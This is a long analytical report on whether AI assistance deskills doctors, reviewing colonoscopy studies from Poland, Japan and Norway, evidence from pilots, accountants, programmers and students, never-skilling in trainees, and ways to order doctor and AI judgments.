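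The doctors did not find fewer of the most dangerous growths after the installation. They found about 0.06 advanced adenomas per colonoscopy in both periods, and cancer in six patients before and eight after. In UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, the gastroenterologist Shazia Siddique calls this the one reassurance for patients, since cancers and large polyps are easier to see. So any real decline was probably in finding small adenomas.

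#### Whether the patients changed

Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, in the middle of the study. The centers used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies in the analysis rose from 795 to 1,382, of which 734 used AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggests in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that doing nearly twice as many procedures may have left doctors tired or hurried. But the count excludes the screening colonoscopies they had stopped doing, so they may not have been any busier.

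A change in the patients is a more serious concern. The second group was slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, and included more men, which should raise it. Adjusting for these differences hardly changed the odds ratio, which was 0.70 before the adjustment. But the researchers could adjust only for what the centers had recorded, and they did not know why 37% of the patients had come for a colonoscopy. If people from the waiting list had milder complaints and fewer adenomas, the detection rate would have fallen even with no change in how the doctors worked.

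Zhou (2025) adds in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that it is unclear whether every patient examined without AI after the installation was randomly assigned to that group. The study also had no comparison centers without the software, which the American study of Veterans Health Administration hospitals did have.

On days with the software, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found without it before the installation. In an earlier randomized trial, the same software raised the detection rate by about a fifth. If the doctors and patients had stayed the same, the rate with the software should therefore have been about 34%. It should have been about that high even if the doctors had become careless on days without the software. Unless the software worked much worse in these centers than in the trial, something must have lowered the results on both kinds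 of day. The patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have searched less well whether the software was on or not.

#### Lost skill or less careful searching

Three months is a short time to lose a skill practiced for 28 years, as Osmani also points out. The doctors also kept practicing unaided. They averaged about 42 diagnostic colonoscopies each in the period before the software arrived, and about 34 without it in the period afterward. That is about 11 patients a month, so it is hard to believe that they forgot what a polyp looks like.

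Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on AI may become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. They don't claim that the doctors lost skill, despite the word "deskilling" in their title, and they told The Hospitalist that the results pointed to "a genuine change in behavior". Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, gastroenterologists at Sheba Medical Center in Israel, support this explanation in a letter to the journal. They cite an eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes traveled a shorter distance over the image when they used detection software, as if the doctors were waiting for a box to appear. But that experiment measured doctors with the software on. The Polish records also didn't include how long each doctor took to withdraw the camera, which could have shown whether they hurried when the software was off.

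van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, propose "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practice that part less and direct their attention elsewhere. A colonoscopist might spend less effort on watching each frame and more on exposing hidden folds of the bowel or deciding which polyps matter. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that doctors need when the software is missing or wrong. Their account predicts that something else should have improved while adenoma detection fell. Nobody measured how well the Polish doctors exposed the folds, so the idea is untested, and the unchanged number of advanced adenomas gives no sign of such an improvement.

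#### Who declined most

Rates fell most at the centers where they had been highest before the installation. One center's rate went from 39.7% to about 28%, while the rates at the two that had started at about 22% fell less. Siddique finds it paradoxical that the best performers gain least from AI and may lose most from it. Budzyń and colleagues mention a simpler possibility, regression to the mean. A center with an unusually high rate over three months has probably had some luck and will tend to do worse in the next three. This could explain why rates fell most at the best centers, but not why they fell at all four.

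The decline was also uneven among the doctors. The five women's detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop small enough that it could be due to chance. If each group had kept its earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients, about 26 of them patients of the women. The overall decline therefore depends heavily on five doctors, and nobody has explained why their rate fell so much more than their colleagues' did.

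Even if the decline was real, it may have been smaller than six points. With this many patients, the study had a good chance of detecting a fall of six or seven points but only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a fall of three. A study that can reliably detect only large effects tends to overestimate the effects it detects.

Budzyń and colleagues think their result may also cast doubt on earlier trials that found a benefit from the software. The doctors who worked without AI in those trials may have done worse than usual because they had become used to having it. At the Polish centers, comparing results with and without AI in the second period alone would suggest that AI raised detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, but the same doctors had reached 28.4% before they used it. Zhou replies that this argument is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group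 had used AI before.

### Three years in a Japanese hospital

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found no decline in unaided detection at a Japanese center between January 2021 and December 2023. Half the endoscopy rooms had detection software, and the center divided patients equally between the two kinds of room. Doctors worked both with and without the software throughout. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with the software to 2,356 similar patients examined without it.

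The study tracked the doctors' results with a running total called a cumulative sum. In a simple version, a doctor who should find adenomas in 25% of patients adds 0.75 to her total each time she finds one and subtracts 0.25 each time she doesn't. The total stays roughly level if she performs as expected, rises if she does better and falls if she does worse. In rooms without the software, doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the study improved over the three years. The weaker doctors' results did not change significantly.

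The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this the first robust evidence that long-term use does not deskill doctors. (It also says that less experienced doctors declined most in the Polish study, although all 19 doctors in that study were highly experienced.) But over three years, experience or better equipment could have improved the doctors' results enough to hide a slight decline caused by the software. Neither study had a comparison group of doctors who never used the software, so neither can separate its effect from other changes. The editorial acknowledges that the three-year study took place at one center, included no beginners, and had developers of the software on its team.

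Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, question whether the adenoma detection rate is still a good measure of skill. They argue that the rate predicts cancer probably because it reflects how thoroughly a doctor inspects the bowel. Software that marks tiny polyps can raise the rate without making the inspection more thorough. They note that in the Japanese study the rate of invasive cancer was more than twice as high in the group examined without the software. They suggest that the software may draw doctors' attention away from serious growths and towards trivial ones.

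*Reply to Henry and East*, by the Japanese team, reports that doctors found 31 invasive cancers without the software and 16 with it, and 79 high-grade adenomas without it and 72 with it. The reply's percentages make the gap look larger, at 1.8% against 0.7% for cancers and 4.6% against 3.0% for high-grade adenomas. They fit the counts only if they are shares of all the growths found, and the software led doctors to find many more small ones. As shares of patients, the figures are about 1.3% and 0.7% for cancers, and 3.4% and 3.1% for high-grade adenomas, so the difference in cancers remains but the difference in high-grade adenomas almost disappears.

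The team answers that the cancers averaged about two centimeters across, too large for the software to make much difference, so the patients probably differed in ways the matching missed. This explanation is plausible, but it weakens the reassuring result. If the matching missed differences large enough to double the number of cancers, it may also have missed changes in how many adenomas there were to find.

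### Taking the software away again

A Norwegian trial measured the same doctors before they had the software, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors at three clinics between November 2021 and June 2025. Six of the doctors had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The software was GI Genius, which the Italian and American studies also used. A colonoscopy counted as a success if the doctor found at least one polyp that he or she judged to be five millimeters or larger. Norway's national quality registry uses this measure because it does not require a laboratory result.

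| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal | Odds ratio, after compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Among the experienced doctors, three did better after the removal than before and three did worse, which is about what chance would produce. The figures for the less experienced group are harder to interpret, because three of its members did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and the patients in that phase were older and more often had symptoms. (What happens to people who learn with AI from the start is a separate matter.)

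The Polish and Norwegian results seem to contradict each other, but the two studies differed in what they measured and when:

| | Poland | Japan | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided colonoscopies took place | Between days with the software | Between sessions in rooms with the software | After its removal |
| Period | About six months | Three years | Three phases, usually several months each |
| A success was | Any adenoma | Any adenoma | Any polyp of at least 5 mm |
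| Unaided result | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | No decline | 28.3% to 27.2% (experienced doctors) |
| Main weakness | The patients may have changed | Other improvements may hide a decline | Experienced doctors may not have relied on the software |

The Norwegian measure leaves out polyps smaller than five millimeters. These are the easiest to miss, and the Polish doctors' unchanged results for advanced adenomas suggest that small growths accounted for most of the decline in their detection rate. If doctors used to the software miss more tiny polyps but still find the larger ones, the adenoma detection rate will fall but the Norwegian measure will hardly change.

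The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from the software while they had it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have disliked it, and a few found its sound signal disturbing. Doctors who ignore a tool can't become dependent on it, so their steady results are weak evidence of what happens to doctors who rely on it.

Pedersen and colleagues emphasize the timing. The Polish doctors used AI on some days and not on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors knew in the last phase that the AI was gone. If using AI makes doctors less attentive for a while, the effect should be strongest when they switch back and forth, and it should fade once the software is gone. This would favor inattention over lost skill as the explanation of the Polish result. However, the Norwegian trial averaged each doctor's results over the whole last phase, so it can't show whether the doctors were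 worse in the first few weeks and then recovered.

The Polish and Norwegian results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. By a standard calculation, which ignores differences between doctors, the Norwegian trial had about a 90% chance of detecting a six-point fall among the experienced doctors, but only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a three-point fall. The confidence intervals for the odds ratio overlap, running from 0.53 to 0.89 in the Polish study and from 0.76 to 1.12 in the Norwegian one. An odds ratio of 0.8 lies within both and would mean a fall of about four points from a rate of 28%. A decline of that size would be well worth preventing if it happened everywhere, and a much larger one looks unlikely outside the Polish centers.

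### From finding polyps to weighing evidence

Outside colonoscopy, there is very little evidence. Sánchez searched the literature up to August 2026 for studies of doctors' unassisted performance after they had used AI, and found only the Polish one. The search found no studies of doctors who had used an LLM, but it missed the Japanese and Norwegian studies, so it may have missed others. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for specialists in ultrasound, states that there is no direct evidence of deskilling in their field. *Radiology Staff Experiences With Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Radiology Practice* says that the extent to which deskilling may occur in radiology still needs investigation.

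Some writers have used the Polish result to fill the gap. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* treats it as the clearest real-world demonstration that AI support can weaken unaided diagnosis, and suggests that psychologists who use diagnostic tools might similarly become worse at forming and testing hypotheses. They might, but a colonoscopist who misses a polyp has usually failed to see or recognize something on a screen. A doctor who misdiagnoses the young man with abdominal pain may have noticed every finding and still made a mistake in reasoning, such as overestimating how common appendicitis is or counting guarding and rebound tenderness as separate evidence.

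Diagnostic reasoning may hold up better than visual search. Searching a moving image requires constant attention, which can slip within minutes, whereas a doctor's knowledge of how diseases present took years to build and probably fades slowly. She also still reasons unaided when she doesn't consult an LLM, and when she does, she may learn from its explanations, which a green box doesn't provide.

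But the way doctors use LLMs could also make the loss worse. The Polish software was on or off according to the date, so the doctors still had to examine patients of every kind without it. A doctor chooses when to consult an LLM, and she is most likely to do so when a case is difficult. She may keep diagnosing ordinary appendicitis without help while losing practice on the difficult cases, where her judgment matters most. Her overall accuracy without the LLM could then look normal for years. To detect the loss, researchers would have to test her on difficult cases and check whether she still changes her estimate by the right amount when she gets a new finding.

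### Pilots and accountants

Other occupations have used automation for much longer. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues say that excessive automation has weakened pilots' manual skills, and cite *Flying the Needles*, a 2016 study by Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann. In the study, airline pilots landed by hand in a simulator, using only basic instruments. Long-haul pilots flew less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. Long-haul pilots get less practice partly because their longer flights mean fewer landings, so this is evidence about disuse in general, not only about autopilots.

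An experiment on pilots' thinking is closer to diagnosis. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still read the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they seldom did so at work. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and noticing that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

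If doctors are like these pilots, a doctor who has relied on an LLM for ten years will still be able to examine the young man's abdomen and recognize guarding, but she will be slower to think of a kidney stone or to notice that the blood count doesn't fit the diagnosis. But the experiment was small, and it didn't measure the pilots before they began to use automation, so it can't show how much skill they had lost.

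Accountants in another study had gone longer without practice. The information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila and his colleagues studied accountants who had worked for more than a decade with an automated system that did not use AI. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that when the system was gone, the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. A loss of skill is much more plausible here than in Poland, because the accountants had left these tasks to the software for years. But this is one case, with no comparison group of similar accountants who had kept doing the work by hand. Together, the two cases suggest that deskilling depends less on whether professionals have an automated system than on how much of the task they still do themselves, and for how long.

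### Skills that may safely lapse

Doctors can lose a skill without harming anyone. In Rosenbluth's *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, Robert Wachter, who heads the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, responds to the Polish study by asking whether the loss matters. Many doctors today would struggle to examine a heart and lungs as doctors did in the 18th century, before the stethoscope, and their patients are no worse off.

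A more recent example comes from surgery. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, used to worry that younger colleagues trained in laparoscopic and robotic surgery, which need only small cuts, would not know how to open the abdomen and fix a complication. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says they can deal with many of those complications without opening it (Tanner, 2026, *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*). This is one surgeon's recollection, and some patients still need open surgery, but it shows that a better tool can remove the need for the skill it displaced.

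How much the loss matters depends partly on how often doctors have to work without the system. Suppose detection software raises a doctor's adenoma detection rate by eight points when it is on, as in an analysis of 44 randomized trials that Zhou cites, and lowers it by six points when it is off, as in Poland. Her patients are better off on average if

gain with the software × share of procedures with it > loss without it × share of procedures without it

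With these figures, the software is worth having if it is on for more than about 43% of procedures. At 95%, the average rate rises by 7.3 points. A hospital with reliable equipment might sensibly accept the loss of unaided skill if its doctors search as well as before when the software is on, but the Polish rate of 25.3% with the software leaves some doubt about whether they do.

The calculation also leaves out the doctor's role in checking the system. Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist who published an editorial alongside the Polish study, argues in Rosenbluth's article that AI differs from earlier tools because people must supervise it for as long as it is in use. A system trained on data from a particular time may become less accurate as patients and equipment change. A doctor who can no longer diagnose abdominal pain may not notice when an LLM gets it wrong. Earlier advances didn't depend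 on the old skills in this way. Doctors can use a stethoscope even if they couldn't manage without one, and a surgeon can see that a newer operation has stopped the bleeding without knowing the older one.

Whether a skill can safely lapse depends on whether someone or something else would catch the resulting errors. A doctor who can't remember an antibiotic dose loses little, because she or a pharmacist can look it up. She can also safely forget how to add up an Alvarado score if a program does it correctly and she can check the sum. Losing the ability to notice that a patient doesn't fit the diagnosis is much riskier, at least while the hospital still relies on her to overrule the system.

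## What happens to doctors who train with AI

Residents, who are doctors in specialist training, learn to diagnose by making the judgments that an AI system can make for them. An experienced doctor who relies on the system could lose a skill she already has, but a resident who accepts its diagnoses from her first week on the ward may never learn to diagnose abdominal pain without it.

### How diagnostic expertise forms

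Students first learn a disease as a list of facts. With practice, the facts turn into an illness script, a remembered pattern of who gets the disease, how it starts and how it usually develops. The paper *Ontological deskilling* describes how these patterns come to guide a doctor's attention before she begins to reason deliberately. An experienced surgeon may suspect appendicitis within a minute of meeting a patient.

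A resident can't learn these patterns from reading alone. Suppose she examines the young man, considers appendicitis, gastroenteritis and a kidney stone, and settles on gastroenteritis because he has been vomiting. A scan then shows an inflamed appendix. She reviews the history, sees that the pain came before the vomiting, and remembers to ask about the order next time. She could learn this because she had committed to a diagnosis and knew which finding had led her to it.

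Trainees need to do many colonoscopies to become good at finding adenomas. Altal, Jadallah and colleagues (2026) cite a study in which trainees still missed a quarter of adenomas after about 450 colonoscopies (*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*).

The effect of a ready-made verdict on this process depends on when the resident sees it:

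| Step in learning | She sees the verdict first | She commits first, then sees the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking of possible diagnoses | She starts from the system's answer | She practices this, and the output may add one she missed |
| Weighing the findings and committing | She has little left to decide | She practices this in full |
| Finding out whether she was wrong | She learns only whether the system was wrong | She gets a quick comparison, and later the final diagnosis |
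| Correcting the stored pattern | She has no estimate of her own to correct | She can look for the finding she misjudged |

The comparison in the third row could benefit a resident, because she may never hear what happened to a patient she sent home, but the system's accuracy limits that benefit. Suppose each case has two possible diagnoses, she is right in 70 of 100 cases and the system in 90, and their errors are unrelated. They disagree in 34 cases, and the system is right in 27 of them, so it corrects her about four times for each time it misleads her. Once she is also right in 90 cases, they disagree in 18 and each is right in nine. She then can't learn from a disagreement which of them is right, and has to learn from scans, operations and laboratory results.

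### Never-skilling and mis-skilling

In *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025) distinguish two ways training with AI can fail. Never-skilling means failing to develop an essential skill, which could happen to a resident who always sees the AI's diagnosis before forming their own. Mis-skilling means that a system's errors or biases reinforce incorrect behavior. If an LLM regularly underestimates appendicitis in older patients, a resident who learns from it will do the same.

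Mis-skilling, or learning the AI's mistakes, may be harder to detect than a failure to learn. A resident who has never learned to diagnose abdominal pain will visibly struggle when the system is down, whereas one who has learned the system's mistakes will be quick and confident. Random errors are less dangerous in this respect because they form no consistent pattern that a resident could learn over many cases.

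Abdulnour and colleagues worry about learners handing clinical reasoning over to AI, though they don't object to leaving it routine work, which can free a learner's attention for harder tasks. They cite a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed wrong LLM answers to clinical scenarios. Students who miss an error can then learn it as fact.

An article by JMIR, a publisher of digital health journals, describes three ways never-skilling could happen. Students may never develop clinical reasoning because AI supplies the answers, may not learn when to trust an output and when to verify it, and may stop monitoring their own reasoning. Not learning when to trust or verify an output would undermine the policy of doctors keeping their own verdict when they are certain, because a doctor can't learn when she is right if she never forms a verdict to compare with the outcome.

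All this is still largely a prediction. Monnerat's *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education* comments on a 2026 *Nature Medicine* article by Ke and colleagues about never-skilling. He calls never-skilling a risk model and a research agenda, and notes that there is not yet direct causal evidence in clinical trainees.

### Trainees with the system switched off

To detect never-skilling, researchers have to let some people train with AI and others without it, then test both groups unaided. Altal and colleagues pooled five randomized colonoscopy trials with 3,158 patients. Four studied doctors in formal training, including some who had never done a colonoscopy independently, and the fifth studied qualified doctors who had done fewer than 2,000 colonoscopies. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 46.2% of patients with detection software and 38.2% without it.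 The trials show that the software helps trainees find adenomas while they use it. They don't show whether trainees learn to find more adenomas on their own, because none of the trials tested the doctors afterward with the software off.

The omission matters because early performance tends to last. Altal and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection rates during training predicted their rates afterward, which improved little. A hospital that assessed a trainee by her results with the software could badly misjudge what she can do alone. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a study using logic puzzles in which people performed better with AI help than they later did without it.

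One of the five trials also hints at how mis-skilling might start. Trainees in Hong Kong removed harmless tissue at a rate of 52.1% with the software and 35.0% without it. If they continued at the higher rate after they stopped using the software, they would have learned a bad habit from it, but the trial didn't measure this.

There is still a good argument for leaving the software on. It helps trainees find an adenoma in one more patient out of every 15, by the pooled estimate. A hospital that withholds it so that trainees can practice gives today's patients a somewhat worse examination to benefit later ones. The harm may be small, since the software made no detectable difference in finding advanced adenomas, but the trials had too few of those to be sure.

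The Norwegian trial tested less experienced doctors after removing the software and found no significant change, but all of them had already learned the basics without AI.

A small surgical experiment comes closer to the right design. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained an AI system on videos of experienced surgeons stitching kidneys during robot-assisted operations. Then 24 surgical trainees with less than ten hours of keyhole surgery experience each stitched wounds in pig kidneys ten times over a week. For half of the trainees, chosen at random, the system drew a red line during practice to show where an expert would move the instrument next. All the trainees worked without the line on their first, fifth and tenth attempts.

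The groups performed alike on the first attempt. On the tenth, two days after the last guided practice, the guided group took 310 seconds on average, compared with 383 for the other group. The gaps in the guided group's wounds totaled 5.1 millimeters, compared with 8.3 in the other group's, and assessors who didn't know who had received guidance rated the guided group's technique higher. There was no clear difference in errors between the groups.

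So practice with AI can improve unaided performance, at least for a few days. Zhou and colleagues did not test whether the advantage lasted for months or carried over to patients, and the trainees were less sure that the system reduced their need for guidance. The red line showed trainees how to make a stitch but they still had to make every stitch themselves, whereas an LLM that prints "appendicitis" makes the diagnosis for the trainee.

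There is less evidence on diagnosis. In the mammography experiment with planted errors, inexperienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions most often, which makes mis-skilling plausible for radiology residents. But they could see the suggestions throughout, so the experiment didn't show what they had learned. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, an editorial in *npj Digital Medicine*, discusses two studies of medical students. One was based on students' reports about their supervised use of AI, and such reports can't show whether the students became better at diagnosing patients unaided. The other was a simulation that compared helpful explanations with plausible misinformation. The editorial suggests that the effects may depend on the student and the educational environment.

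### Programmers, schoolchildren and online volunteers

Researchers outside medicine have more often tested what people learned by taking the AI away. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete two short tasks using Trio, a library of Python code that none of them knew. Half could use an AI assistant that would write the correct code if asked. Anthropic, which sells such assistants, reports in its summary of the trial that this group averaged 50% on a quiz taken without AI soon afterward, compared with 67% for those who coded by hand. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

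The gap was largest on questions about finding and explaining errors in code. The programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks, and the researchers suspect that fixing those errors taught them to find errors. This is similar to how a resident learns from a wrong diagnosis.

The researchers also watched screen recordings and grouped the AI users by what they did:

| How programmers used the assistant | Number | Average time | Quiz score |
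|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

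The 12 programmers in the last three rows averaged about 69% on the quiz, roughly the same as those without AI, while the first 12 averaged about 33%. Those who asked only about concepts used the assistant much as a doctor uses a textbook, whereas those who had it write the code delegated the judgment. The groups are tiny, though, and the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so the more able or curious ones may have asked more questions and would have done well anyway.

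*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three larger randomized experiments with online volunteers. In the first two, participants worked through fraction problems, and some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given the model the solutions, so a participant who typed "answer?" got the correct answer. Then the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone had three more problems to solve. The third experiment used the same design with reading comprehension.

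| Experiment | Participants analyzed | Solved afterward, previously with AI | Solved afterward, never with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% |

The gap measured in the first experiment is probably too large. The researchers excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, which removed weak participants from the group without AI but kept weak participants in the AI group if the AI had solved the problems for them. In the second experiment, they screened people with a pretest taken without AI, and the gap shrank from 17 points to six.

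People who had used AI also skipped more problems afterward, although in the second experiment this difference could be due to chance. Adults are unlikely to have forgotten how to do fractions in 15 minutes. Some may have stopped trying, which they could do without losing pay.

In the second experiment, participants who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who said they had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, which looks like the pattern among the programmers. But participants who had access to the AI and said they hadn't used it solved 89%, compared with 77% in the group that never had access. These two groups had much the same practice, so they probably differed in ability or effort from the start, even though their pretest scores were similar. Those who asked for answers and those who asked for hints may also have differed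 from the start.

Bastani and colleagues' 2025 experiment on high school mathematics avoids this problem because its design set the kind of help students got. According to Liu and colleagues, students who practiced with GPT-4 did worse later without it, and a version designed to guide their learning partly reduced the harm. The experiment is also closer to medical training than the fractions experiments are, because the students were practicing material they were meant to learn.

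Studying with AI can help people learn. In a supervised trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, those who could use an AI assistant while studying scored higher on a later test taken without it. According to *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), one study session without AI raised scores by about one standard deviation, and access to AI added roughly a quarter of that gain. A smaller benefit remained a week later. Students with AI were more likely to break the rules on the first test, which may have inflated their scores. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that the gains went mainly to students who had the assistant explain concepts. Those who used it to generate text lost their gains when they no longer had it.

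### What carries over to residency

The experiments make it plausible that a resident will learn little from a step she leaves to an AI system. Programmers who let the assistant find their errors did worst on the quiz, and finding errors was a major part of it. There is no apparent reason medical residents would be an exception. Like the programmers, they work under time pressure, and asking for the answer is usually the quickest way to finish.

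The size of the effect doesn't carry over to residency, because participants used AI for minutes or hours and were tested soon afterward, whereas residency lasts for years. A small loss in each case could add up to a large one over thousands of patients. The loss could also disappear, because a resident has to explain her reasoning to supervisors, finds out from how patients' illnesses develop when she was wrong, and has examinations to pass. She is also much more motivated than a volunteer paid a few dollars to solve fractions, and she can't skip a patient.

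The fractions experiments also couldn't test for mis-skilling, because the researchers gave the AI the correct answers, whereas residents will use systems that are sometimes wrong.

Examinations without AI may matter more than they seem to. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice and contest website, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records suggested reliance on AI tended to improve more slowly, except those linked to two major competitions, the International Collegiate Programming Contest and the International Olympiad in Informatics. One explanation is that competitions that prohibit AI select people who used it to learn more and exclude those who used it to avoid practicing. If so, a profession that tests people without AI can still identify those who have the skill, though the tests don't increase the number of skilled people.

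### Who will check the systems

Today's residents will later supervise new residents, grade AI systems and investigate their errors. If many of them can't diagnose patients independently, the profession may become worse at noticing when a system is wrong. El Tarhouny and Farghaly (2026), in *Deskilling dilemma*, warn that hospitals could lose collective expertise and the capacity to train new doctors. Their article is an opinion piece, and it acknowledges that the evidence is limited and fragmented. The links in the argument are not equally well supported:

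| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Residents who adopt verdicts learn less from their cases | Short experiments outside medicine, with mixed results |
| The weakness lasts after training | Trainees' detection rates predict later ones, but it is unknown whether this holds for a weakness caused by AI |
| The profession has fewer independent judges | Conjecture |
| Researchers develop and test systems using expert judgment | Well documented for many systems |
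| Less skilled judges miss more of a system's errors | Supported by the mammography experiment, but conjecture for a whole profession |

Some AI systems depend heavily on experts. The suturing system learned from operations by five senior urologists, and two others judged most of the trainees' results. Attending physicians also graded the diagnoses in the Harvard and Beth Israel study of emergency patients.

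Suppose researchers test a diagnostic system by counting how often it agrees with experts, in cases with two possible diagnoses. If its errors and theirs are unrelated,

agreement = share both get right + share both get wrong

If the system is right in 90% of cases and the experts in 95%, they agree in 86%. If the system's accuracy then falls to 80%, agreement falls to 77%, a nine-point drop that researchers would probably notice. If the experts are right in only 75% of cases, the same decline in the system lowers agreement from 70% to 65%. Researchers would need nearly five times as many cases to detect this smaller drop as reliably.

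Experts who have learned the system's errors would be an even worse standard for judging it. If the system and the experts are each right in 80 of 100 cases, and the experts share 15 of the system's 20 errors, they agree in those 15 cases and in the 75 that both get right. Judged against the experts' answers, the system appears to be 90% accurate, and it would appear more accurate if the experts adopted more of its errors.

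A few hundred well-trained specialists could validate AI systems for a whole country, even if most doctors relied on AI. This would protect formal testing, but the doctor treating the young man might still be unable to tell that an LLM had misdiagnosed him. The specialists would also need enough unaided practice to become experts.

A stronger reply, which succeeds for many diagnoses, is that patient outcomes can replace expert opinion as the standard. If a surgeon removes an appendix, a laboratory can establish whether it was inflamed. MASAI counted the cancers that appeared after screening, and those women had cancer whether or not any radiologist had suspected it. Outcomes can also expose mistakes that experts and AI systems share, which can't be found by checking one against the other.

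However, outcomes are often slow or incomplete. Researchers in the MASAI trial had to wait up to two years to count interval cancers. Altal and colleagues report that each additional percentage point in a doctor's adenoma detection rate is associated with about a 3% lower risk of interval cancer, but the estimate comes from observational studies, and none of the five trials measured cancer. The diagnosis can also determine which outcomes anyone sees. If an LLM diagnoses gastroenteritis and the young man goes home, no laboratory examines his appendix. If it bursts and he goes to another hospital, staff at the first may never learn of the mistake.

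Someone also has to decide what counts as the disease. Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently, and no amount of patient data could have settled which definition to use. Even when the outcomes are clear, they may show that more patients with appendicitis are going home undiagnosed but not why. To find out, a doctor has to read those patients' records and recognize what the system missed.

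## Ways to divide the work between doctor and system

A hospital that wants doctors who can still recognize what a system missed can change when they see its output, how much of it they see and in which cases. The same AI model can work in any of these arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who judges first | What the doctor sees | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict first | System | The verdict, from the start | Doctor |
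| Doctor commits first | Doctor | The verdict, after she has written down her own | Doctor |
| Safety net | Doctor | An alert if the system detects a likely error | Doctor |
| Objections only | Doctor | Questions and missing evidence, but no diagnosis | Doctor |
| Verdict with a warning cue | System | The verdict and a rating of how far to trust it | Doctor |
| Allocation | Whoever gets the case | Only the cases that the software leaves to her | Doctor or system |

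### Committing before seeing the verdict

Goh and colleagues let physicians use GPT-4 however they liked, and it barely helped them. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues used the same written cases but fixed the order in which the physician and the system worked. They gave 70 US physicians, 39 of them residents, a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. In one group, 27 physicians saw its diagnoses before giving their own. The other 43 answered first using ordinary references, pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and could then revise them. The system also compared its diagnoses with the physician's and listed evidence for and against each.

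The physicians who saw the AI's diagnoses first scored 85% on average. Those who answered first scored 75% before seeing the AI's output and 82% afterward. The 75% is the trial's only measure of work without AI, so some of that group's improvement might have come from looking at the case a second time. GPT-4 alone scored 87%, not significantly different from the scores of the physicians using it.

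The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance, and the trial was too small to reliably detect a difference of less than about ten points. But on the final diagnosis and next steps alone, physicians who saw the output first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). Doctors who commit to an answer first may be reluctant to change their minds.

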